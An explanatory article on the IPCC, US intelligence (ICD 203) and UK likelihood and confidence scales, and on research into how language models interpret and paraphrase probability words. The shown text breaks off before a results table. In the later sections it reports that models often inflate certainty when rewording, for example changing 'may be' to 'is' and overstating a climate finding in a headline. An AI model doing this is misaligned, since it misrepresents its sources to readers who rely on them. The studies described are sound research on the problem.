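# How language models handle the likelihood and confidence scales of the IPCC and intelligence agencies

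## How standardized likelihood and confidence scales work

Institutions use standardized likelihood and confidence scales to give ordinary words of uncertainty fixed meanings. A likelihood scale assigns each probability word a range of numerical probabilities. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, "likely" means 66 to 100%. A confidence level, such as "medium confidence", is a separate label for how good the basis of a judgement is. American and British intelligence agencies keep scales of both kinds. The scales serve readers who have to act on expert judgements they cannot check. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now reword, summarize and draft texts that use these scales, and can easily lose the fixed meanings when they change the wording.

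### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence community judged in an estimate, NIE 29-51, that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was surprised because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

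Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had worked on the sentence and agreed to it. Each had had somewhat different odds in mind, from about 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the highest, so some had thought an attack improbable and others probable. This shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. The office had by then produced twenty-nine estimates, and for five months the board might have been agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

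Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to each of eleven expressions, but gave this up because the evidence behind intelligence judgements could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not infer them from the words anyway. They then started from the numbers and defined five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They gave "possible" no odds. Writers were to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose chances nobody could estimate, and were never to modify it with "serious" or "distinct". Kent's list of accepted synonyms for "possible" includes "may", "might" and "could".

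Some colleagues liked the chart and pinned it to their office walls. Others laughed at it, and a group Kent calls the "poets", in contrast to the "mathematicians" on his own side, opposed it on principle. One of them thought Kent was giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word. Kent conceded this but deplored it. Rank also made the chart hard to enforce, because nobody could tell the head of the CIA, who presided over the final review, that a phrase he had just written in was not allowed.

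Wark's survey of how people understood estimative terms, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave some reason to think that a modest vocabulary could work. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest. Kent nevertheless gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Kent's essay appeared in the CIA's journal in the fall of 1964, and according to the note that later introduced it to new readers, his attempt to put numbers on such judgements did not prevail.

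### Three likelihood scales

Tables much like Kent's have since become official policy. The IPCC's table appears in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), which is still the working guidance. The Sixth Assessment Report also used it, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a volume on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. For the seventh cycle, now under way, the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by a steering committee for workshop participants, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements.

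The American scale is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets analytic standards for all US intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence signed the current text in January 2015, and the director's office (ODNI) published it as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Technical amendments have since covered yearly training and the ombuds who hears complaints about biased analysis. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public website, gives June 2023 as the latest approval date, and ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the directive.

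Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post that sets standards for analysts across the British government. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed the first common yardstick in the early 2000s. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, dated 24 March 2025, and its government web page shows no later update.

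The table below compares the three scales. Each row lists the closest equivalent terms, though the match is often rough. A slash separates ICD 203's two sets of terms, and an asterisk marks extra IPCC terms that the 2010 note allows "when appropriate".

| IPCC | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain(ly) / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
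| Extremely likely*: 95–100% | | |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| More likely than not*: over 50 to 100% | | |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
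| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Extremely unlikely*: 0–5% | | |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: over 0 to about 5% |

The institutions disagree on when to use words instead of numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC author teams to give the full probability distribution or a range such as 90 to 95%, without the likelihood terms, where there is enough information. The UK government guidance deliberately uses words, because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. It also advises analysts against sentences of the form "if X happened, Y might follow", because "might" suggests a judgement without making clear what it is.

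### Nested and dividing ranges

The important difference in the table is that the IPCC's ranges are nested, while those in ICD 203 divide the scale and meet only at their endpoints. The IPCC's "likely" runs up to 100%, so it includes "very likely", which in turn includes "virtually certain". In ICD 203, "likely" stops at 80%, so an event with a 90% probability is "very likely" but not "likely".

An IPCC "likely" is best read as "at least about two in three". The note calls the boundaries "fuzzy", so the difference between 65% and 67% doesn't matter. A team that believed the probability was 95% would normally choose a stronger term, since the note's guidance is to use the wording that conveys the most information. But "likely" does not rule out 95%, and reading it as "between 66 and 90%" adds an upper limit that isn't in the table.

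The same probability can land on quite different words:

- At 85%, an outcome is "very likely" under ICD 203 and "highly likely" in Britain, but only "likely" at the IPCC.
- At 60%, it is "likely" in both intelligence scales. At the IPCC it is "about as likely as not", or "more likely than not" if the authors use the extra term.
- At 40%, it is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author.

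The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, while adjacent ranges in ICD 203 share endpoints. The yardstick has no term for 77%, for example. These gaps matter less in practice than they seem to, because every boundary is approximate and falls on a multiple of five. An analyst who estimates in steps of five percentage points will find a term for every value except 50%.

Because of that missing word, rephrasing a British judgement in terms of the opposite outcome may change its meaning. Under ICD 203, "it is likely that there will be no attack" (55 to 80%) converts exactly into "an attack is unlikely" (20 to 45%). The IPCC's terms also convert, apart from a one-point difference due to rounding. On the British scale, the same sentence gives an attack a chance of about 25 to 45%, which covers all of "unlikely" and part of "realistic possibility".

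The tables don't guarantee that analysts will follow them or that readers will understand the words as defined. Experiments can test how readers understand them. The 2010 note warns that people interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

### Confidence levels

A probability expresses how likely something is, and a confidence level indicates how strong the evidence for that estimate is. The same probability could rest on forty years of measurements or on a single informant.

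An IPCC author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, in which confidence increases toward robust evidence and high agreement. The team then assigns the finding one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

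Mastrandrea and colleagues allow the same combination of evidence and agreement to yield different confidence levels, and they leave some boxes in the grid without a level. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the chapter team should report only those two grades. Authors should present findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern and explain why they include them, which presumably makes higher levels more common among published findings. Each key finding should have a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the team weighed the evidence.

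A team can offer a likelihood as well as a confidence level only if it knows enough about the quantity. If the authors can tell only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they assign a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should attach a likelihood or probability to it when possible. If they can work out a full probability distribution, they should present it. Where the relevant processes are poorly understood, they should give only the grades for evidence and agreement, under the note's rules, without a confidence level. They should never use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

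The note states that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. For example, anyone who has examined a coin can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. A forecast of 50% for an election in a country without opinion polls would deserve low confidence, although the number is the same. An institution can also have high confidence that something is very unlikely, in which case "high confidence" goes with a probability near zero.

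The IPCC came to this position late. Its fourth assessment treated both confidence and likelihood as ways to assess uncertainty quantitatively, and the three working groups followed different practices. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the fourth and fifth assessments, describes the 2010 guidance as an effort to better distinguish the two. But Janzwood reports in *Confident, likely, or both* that critics found that Fifth Assessment Report authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, finds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than the transparent, replicable process they should follow. Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, co-wrote that criticism. A published confidence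 level is therefore a considered opinion about the evidence, and another competent team could sometimes choose an adjacent level.

Intelligence agencies base their confidence levels on different criteria from the IPCC's, so "high confidence", like "likely", does not mean the same thing across institutions. ICD 203 refers to the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and to the analysts' understanding of the topic. It mentions "high confidence" as an example but contains no table of levels. The UK government has three ratings, High, Moderate and Low, which analysts assign by considering the available information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A British rating therefore also reflects how easily the judgement could change, whereas the IPCC's grid has no axis for volatility.

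### Likelihood and confidence in one sentence

A single IPCC sentence can include both a likelihood term and a confidence level. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) discusses a prominent example from the 2013 report about climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The report described climate sensitivity as likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence), and very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence). On a plain reading, each confidence level applies to the whole likelihood statement. The report therefore expresses high confidence that "likely" is the right word for the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C, not that the true value lies in it.

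The 2010 note says that in most cases a team will give either a likelihood or a confidence level, not both. When a likelihood appears alone, the convention is that confidence is "high" or "very high", and the team need not say so. The note also calls for confidence at that level before a team assigns a likelihood, a condition that the "medium confidence" in the sensitivity finding does not meet. The reports contain likelihoods alone, confidence levels alone, and both together. A reader who does not know the convention cannot tell that a likelihood given alone implies high or very high confidence.

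A likelihood word also reflects judgement that the underlying numbers do not show. The 2013 IPCC report found that greenhouse gases had likely contributed between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. Dethier traces that range to two studies, each of which reported a 90% confidence interval. "Very likely" begins at 90%, but the IPCC authors chose "likely", so changing the word to match the studies would overrule their judgement. The statistical methods behind the words also vary. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value nine times in ten, which does not mean that this particular interval has a 90% probability of containing it. Elsewhere, as with climate sensitivity, the IPCC relies on Bayesian studies, which do produce probabilities for particular intervals. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible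 the evidence is with a hypothesis according to the best available method.

To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids intelligence products from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may write, "The coalition will very likely collapse before June. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source." Writing "We judge with low confidence that the coalition will very likely collapse before June" would break the rule and leave many readers wondering whether the two labels cancel out. The directive also requires analysts to choose one of its two sets of terms, and strongly encourages them not to mix terms from both sets, such as "likely" and "probable", in one product. If they do, they must add a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability.

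Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short part of an IPCC report, line by line, and they sometimes dispute these terms. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session, where Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. Germany asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as fact. The authors replied that it was not a statement of fact, since natural variability can be high in the near term. The note permits authors to drop all qualifiers where the evidence is overwhelming, so leaving out a scale term can be a deliberate choice.

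### What rewriting can do to a scale term

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and then tune to follow instructions. Most of that text uses "likely" in its ordinary sense, without a table that assigns it a probability range, so a model's choice among "likely", "probably" and "may" follows ordinary usage unless its instructions supply a scale.

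A scale term is any word or label that an institution's table defines. To see what a model does to such terms, suppose an IPCC-style source contains this invented sentence: "Maize yields in the region will likely fall by 2050 (high confidence)."

A rewrite follows the scale if it keeps each scale term, or states its range correctly, and applies it to the same claim. The rest of the sentence can change. For example, "By 2050 the region will likely harvest less maize per hectare (high confidence)" keeps "likely" and "high confidence" with the claim they originally described.

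Blurring means dropping a scale term, replacing it with an undefined word, or merging likelihood with confidence. A typical example is "Maize yields in the region may fall by 2050." "May" has no range in any of the three tables, so the reader can't tell a 70% risk from a 5% one, even though the sentence is not false. Merging is harder to spot. In "Scientists have high confidence that maize yields in the region will fall by 2050", the label "high confidence" comes from the source, where it applied to the judgment that a fall is likely. The new sentence drops "likely" and applies the label to the fall itself.

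Inflation is a change in wording that makes a claim sound more certain than its source did. If the source says that maize yields in a region will "likely" fall by 2050 (high confidence), changing "likely" to "very likely" inflates the claim by raising the lower bound of its probability from 66% to 90%. Deflation makes a claim sound less certain, as when "likely" becomes "about as likely as not". Both terms describe how certain a text sounds, not whether the claim is true. If yields do fall, the inflated sentence will seem accurate in hindsight, but it will still have misreported what the source said.

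The categories overlap. If the rewrite is "Maize yields in the region will fall by 2050", it is blurring because it drops both scale terms, and inflation because it sounds surer than the original. The effect of deflation also depends on how the scale is structured. Changing an IPCC "very likely" to "likely" is deflation, but the new sentence remains true because the wider range contains the narrower one. The same edit to an American intelligence estimate moves the judgement from 80–95% to 55–80%, so the two sentences can both be right only at the shared endpoint of 80%.

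Copying a sentence word for word can still change its meaning. If a model copies "likely" from an IPCC report into a briefing for American intelligence readers without naming the scale, they may reasonably apply the ICD 203 definition, which is 55 to 80%, instead of the IPCC's 66 to 100%.

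## What numbers models attach to probability words

Without a table defining "likely", a model interprets the word according to ordinary usage. Researchers measure this interpretation by giving a model a probability word, asking for a number from 0 to 100 and comparing its answers with people's. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) instead assigns each word a value based on how often a model is right when it uses that word.

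### Nineteen models and eleven words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested eleven expressions on 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expressions were "impossible", "very unlikely", "possible", "even chance", "very likely", "almost certain" and "certain", along with "likely", "probable" and their opposites.

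The first prompt gave each probability word without a sentence around it and required a single whole number for the probability that the event would happen. It defined 0 as never, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as always, because some models in early trials had treated higher numbers as less likely. A second prompt required the number and a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times for every word.

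The human benchmark comes from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which collected average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", for which some people's answers clustered near zero and others' near 50%.

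The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", a word Kent had refused to give any odds. It averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, and the models also disagreed most among themselves on it.

Models gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. This shift appeared for both positive and negative words and under both prompts, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). It differs from inflation because it makes "likely" more certain but brings "unlikely" closer to 50, which makes it less certain.

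It is less clear whether negative words shift further than positive ones. Under the first prompt, the extra shift averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models (p = 0.05), but the median was only 0.9 points, and a test less sensitive to outliers gave p = 0.067. Under the second prompt, the difference was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry suggestive, since 19 models are too few to detect a small effect reliably. They have better evidence that asking a model for a reason reduces any asymmetry, which happened in 13 of the 19.

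Asking for a reason also made most models' answers more consistent from run to run, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. It led to some odd failures too. For example, when GPT-OSS-20B had to explain its number for "almost certain", it once estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in normal writing and answered 1.

### The gap between opposites

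If "likely" averages 80 and "unlikely" averages 20, the two words mirror each other exactly. Petridis and colleagues measure departures from this with a complementarity gap:

D = mean(word) + mean(opposite) − 100

The models' mean values for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 95.71, which is 4.29 below 100 (D = −4.29). People's means add up to 85 (D = −15). According to *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz), people's sum falls below 100 because they place most positive expressions closer to 50 than the corresponding negative ones.

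The gap matters when someone rephrases a forecast in terms of the opposite outcome. "Rain is likely" and "a dry day is unlikely" should describe the same forecast. But if readers take "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 15%, which gives a D of −15, they will infer a 70% chance of rain from the first sentence and an 85% chance from the second. The rewording shifts the forecast by the size of the gap, which is 15 points for people and about 4 for the average model.

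Since "likely" and "unlikely" mirror each other almost exactly in both ICD 203 and the IPCC's table, models are closer to the tables than people are on this measure. The same holds for the other pairs:

| Pair | D for models | D for people |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |

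The human figures are probably accurate only to within a few points. Mosteller and Youtz put "certain" at 95 and "impossible" at 1, which would make the last gap −4 rather than −2. Individual models also vary around the average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for "unlikely" and "likely".

In the table, the models' means for "unlikely" and "likely" together exceed the human means by 10.7 points. The upward shift averages about 3.5 points per word across the six words in the first three rows. The gap alone cannot show how much of a pair's shift comes from each word.

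### From number to word and back

A model that drafts a briefing has to turn numbers into words as well as words into numbers. To test both directions, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random whole numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model to describe each one with a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they showed the model only its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error is 3 points. They repeated the test five times per number, for a total of 150 trials per model.

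A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 without using the input, so a useful score has to be lower than that. A model that uses only a few values can't reach zero. If it uses k evenly spaced values, each one covers a range 100/k wide, and a random number in that range is on average a quarter of the width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, for which the lowest possible error is 1.67. Its actual error was 4.49, the lowest of the 19 models.

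Twelve models had errors below 9 points. Four did worse than answering 50 every time: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from random pairings of its inputs and outputs, and Llama3-8B's were borderline. Larger models seem to make smaller errors. In the GPT-5 family, errors rose from 4.63 for GPT-5 to 8.98 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4 nano, although these models may differ in more than size.

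A low error in converting numbers to phrases and back shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that turned 75% into "very likely" and "very likely" back into 75% would have no error, even though 75% is outside the range that both the IPCC and the American agencies assign to the phrase. Even a small error can move a number into a different category. ICD 203's "roughly even chance" is ten percentage points wide, so a 52% that comes back as 57% has moved into "likely".

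### Where GPT-4 and people diverged

A University of Southern California preprint, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found less agreement between older models and people. The work later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. Models read short statements containing one of 17 expressions, such as "They will probably launch before us", and estimated the probability that "they" would. Their estimates were compared with those from an online survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4, the more capable model, on 12.

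GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". The two medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Agreement was best at the top and in the middle of the scale, and worse for the everyday words in between that official tables also rely on.

GPT-4's median also differed between English and Chinese prompts, by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 points for "we doubt". Part of this difference may come from the translation, since the Chinese phrases may not mean quite the same thing.

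In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as heights, and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than random choice on all four measures of consistency. But its near-perfect score on one of them was misleading, because it often picked the same phrase for a whole series of questions in which the probability was rising. Asking it to reason step by step helped little.

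In the first experiment, Tang and colleagues asked the model for its own probability of the event after it had read the statement. This makes the numbers harder to interpret, because an answer could reflect both the meaning of "probably" and the probability the model would have given without the statement, for example that a museum is crowded on a weekend.

### The same word in true and false statements

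Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, designed their prompts to separate a speaker's uncertainty from the model's own. They attributed each statement to a named speaker, as in "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how likely the speaker thought the statement was to be true. They first tested 94 people and ten models on 14 expressions of uncertainty, using 60 statements that nobody could check, such as that someone's boss has two pets.

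On these statements, seven of the ten models matched the population's answers more closely than an individual person did on average. GPT-4's mean values differed from the human means by 4.6 points, compared with 8.9 for an individual person and 21.4 for the small model OLMo 7B.

Belem and colleagues then switched to common-knowledge statements, some true and some false. The speaker's probability word should mean the same in both cases, but the six models that agreed best with people gave answers that were on average 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. In a further set of 400 statements, nearly all the models again gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, and the gap reached 17 points for the larger Llama3 model.

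The same thing could happen in writing. In June 2024 Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two matching passages and asked for headlines. In one passage, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change. In the other, they thought it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT overstated the first claim by writing that the scientists "conclude" humans were the primary driver, and made the second vaguer by mentioning only a "possible link".

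This is a serious problem for institutional text, because a model's training data will include many claims about climate change or a well-known conflict. The model might give a higher number to "likely" in a familiar finding than in a surprising one, even though the table assigns both the same range. The models in this experiment are now old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones, but on probability words without statements, so their results don't show whether the effect persists.

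### Model averages against the official ranges

None of these studies compares the models' numbers with the IPCC or ICD 203 ranges. Petridis and colleagues plot their averages and state a figure only for "possible", but readers can estimate the others from the reported gaps.

Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" or a negation to a word roughly halves its distance from the relevant end of the scale. The human values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, so this rule puts "likely" at 70, which is 30 points below 100, and "unlikely" at 15, half that distance above 0. It then predicts 85 for "very likely" and 7.5 for "very unlikely", which add up to 92.5, close to the benchmark sum of 93. The same calculation gives 68 for "probable" and 16 for "improbable".

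The next step is to add the models' shift for each pair. If neither word moved down, "likely" lies between 70 and 81 for the average model, and "unlikely" between 15 and 26. Splitting the shift evenly between the two words would put them at about 75 and 20. The table below gives the resulting estimates, with the stated values for "possible" and "even chance".

| Word | Average model | IPCC | ICD 203 |
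|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85–88 | Outside (90–100%) | Inside (80–95%) |
| Likely | 70–81 | Inside (66–100%) | Inside, or just above (55–80%) |
| Probable | 68–75 | Not defined | Inside (55–80%) |
| Possible | 51 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Even chance | 50 | Inside "about as likely as not" (33–66%) | Inside "roughly even chance" (45–55%) |
| Unlikely | 15–26 | Inside (0–33%) | Near the lower limit (20–45%) |
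| Improbable | 16–23 | Not defined | Near the lower limit (20–45%) |
| Very unlikely | 8–11 | Near the upper limit (0–10%) | Inside (5–20%) |

The clearest mismatch is the IPCC's "very likely". A model that follows its usual sense of the phrase would overstate an 86% finding by calling it "very likely", when the IPCC's table calls for "likely". When reading the IPCC's "very likely", the same model would assume a probability a few points below the lowest the phrase allows.

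The words whose fit with ICD 203 is in doubt are "unlikely" and "improbable". Their human averages of 15 and 16 fall in ICD 203's range for "very unlikely", so the models' upward shift brings their numbers closer to the correct range. The means were also below ICD 203's minimum of 20 in newer data from *Tidy Tuesday* (2026), an online analysis of answers from 5,174 people, at 19 for "unlikely" and 13.4 for "improbable". The higher mean for "unlikely" than in the older data suggests that part of the models' apparent shift could come from the age of the 1990 benchmark, a possibility that Petridis and colleagues acknowledge.

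It is hard to tell whether GPT-4's median for "almost certain" falls within the ICD 203 range of 95 to 99%. The median equaled the human median in the Southern California study, and the middle half of the answers in the survey behind that study, *Perception of Probability Words*, ran from 90 to 98%.

In the same survey, the middle half of answers for "likely" ran from 65% to 75%, so the median was in that range. GPT-4's median differed from it by 15 points. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) illustrates the finding with a model that uses "likely" for 80% and a reader who takes it as 65%, which suggests that GPT-4's median was the higher one. If so, it was between 80% and 90%, which is well within the IPCC's range for "likely" but at or above the ICD 203 ceiling of 80%.

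These are averages across models, and an average inside the range is only weak evidence of agreement with the scale, because individual models can still be well outside it. The IPCC's "likely" also covers a third of the probability scale, so an average can easily fall inside it.

### Why ordinary usage is the wrong standard

A chatbot in conversation can reasonably aim to use probability words as ordinary speakers do. But when an institution publishes a table defining those words, a rewrite of its text is faithful only if it preserves the defined meanings, which ordinary readers don't reliably know. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Without a table, 59% of the best estimates fell inside the ICD 203 range. A model that reproduced these readers' answers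 perfectly would therefore miss the official meaning about two times in five.

Readers do worse with climate reports. In earlier research that Wintle and colleagues summarize, only 21% of readers' best estimates matched the IPCC's ranges when they had no table. Their average estimate for "likely" was 54%, below the IPCC's minimum of 66%.

Institutions also define the same term differently, so a model that follows ordinary usage cannot match them all. NATO's scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* includes, defines "highly likely" as more than 90%, while the British yardstick defines it as about 80 to 90%. GPT-4 and people had the same median for "highly likely", but that number can fit at most one of the two scales.

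Most readers of these reports are ordinary speakers, and a table that defines probability words differently from how they understand them will mislead many of them. Wintle and colleagues discuss scales that researchers would derive from readers' own interpretations. Such scales could well be an improvement, but the institution would have to adopt them openly. If a model substitutes the everyday meaning without saying so, the reader cannot recover the original estimate.

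### Giving the model the table first

The obvious remedy is to put the official table in the model's instructions. Several published experiments come close to testing this, but none appears to have given a model the IPCC's or ICD 203's table and then checked whether its words stayed within the ranges.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, use seven IPCC terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models saw 100 simulated predictions of, for example, a flood or a cancer, and chose the term that described them best. They usually chose the same term when given the same input, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving the models the most probable value, instead of having them work it out, did not solve the problem.

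The prompts apparently gave the terms without their ranges, and the scoring ignored the ranges too. It checked whether higher probabilities received stronger terms, so a model could call 70% "very likely" without penalty. It also penalized models that left terms unused, so a model that followed the IPCC's ranges would lose points. The underlying probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points, and the ranges call for only five of the seven terms at those values.

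In the experiment in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), the models received a table that set "likely", for instance, at 66 to 84. The scale was the researchers' own, and the models answered with numbers, so the results can't show whether they would have used the words correctly. The training method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) ties hedging phrases to fixed numerical bins. Those bins come from human averages, but one could presumably train a model on an institution's ranges in the same way.

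Medicine has a similar problem because European Commission guidelines define terms such as "rare" and "common" differently from how patients understand them. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tests whether chatbots interpret these terms as patients do.

The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that the position of the table could matter. Giving readers a link to the table raised the share of their estimates inside the range only from 59% to 64%, and about half of those readers never clicked the link. Printing the range next to each term raised the share to 82%. A model with the table at the top of its instructions doesn't need to open a link, but it is unknown whether the model would apply the table to every sentence of a long text.

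A good test would focus on probabilities whose labels differ between the scales, such as 85%. A model that calls 85% "very likely" even with the IPCC's table in its instructions is probably following ordinary usage and not applying the table.

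## How certainty changes when models reword text

When a model rewords a finished text, the author has already chosen between "may", "likely" and "is". The model only has to keep each claim as certain as it was, without estimating a probability itself. Belem and colleagues tested how often models do this in *From "May" to "Is"* (2026). The models changed the certainty of a large share of the texts, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it.

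### Measuring a shift in certainty

The study used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which sounded certain and half uncertain. Five models paraphrased each sentence: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In separate tasks, they rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and put each X-ray sentence into simpler language.

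Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source and judged whether one text was clearly more confident, slightly more confident or neither. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models often favor a text for its position. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, tried to resolve the contradiction.

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the judge found a shift in either direction:

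certainty distortion = share inflated + share deflated

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote findings as news, for example, it inflated 49.6% of them and deflated 25.2%, so its certainty distortion was 74.8%.

The distortion rates give slight and clear shifts in certainty equal weight. Counting only clear shifts lowers the rate for news rewriting to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model, so most of the measured changes are slight. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it.

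Belem and colleagues asked 129 American adults with university degrees to compare 20 pairs of sentences each and say which sentence in each pair sounded more certain. These annotators agreed only weakly with one another. The judge agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves, and it came closer to the group's average answer than a typical annotator did. These results reasonably support using the judge to estimate rates over hundreds of pairs, but any single verdict could easily be wrong.

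An earlier trial roughly indicates how often the judge reports a shift in certainty where there is none. The researchers had models deliberately raise or lower the certainty of scientific findings, or leave it unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini recognized 99 of 100 lowered sentences and 91 of 100 raised ones. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated 62 as ties, 9 as more certain and 4 as less certain, and gave contradictory answers on the other 25. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably noise. The final judge used a finer scale and had the stronger model as a backup, so one can't simply subtract 13 points (9 + 4) from the results.

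Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with a small classifier trained on people's certainty ratings. They measured less distortion this way, at 25 to 36% for paraphrased findings and 29 to 42% for news. These figures may be too low, because the same kind of classifier had missed most of the deliberate increases in the trial.

### Results by task and model

Averaged over the four tasks, certainty distortion ranged from 30% to 49% across the five models. News rewriting changed certainty most often, in about 75% of texts for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Distortion was lower for X-ray sentences, ranging from 12.5% to 38.3%.

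Most models raised the certainty of a claim 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed a finding that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time to say that it "is". In another, a paper's "we show" became "our analysis proves".

The researchers ran the news task and the medical paraphrasing task on larger models from three of the families to see whether they did better. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model inflated and the percentage it deflated.

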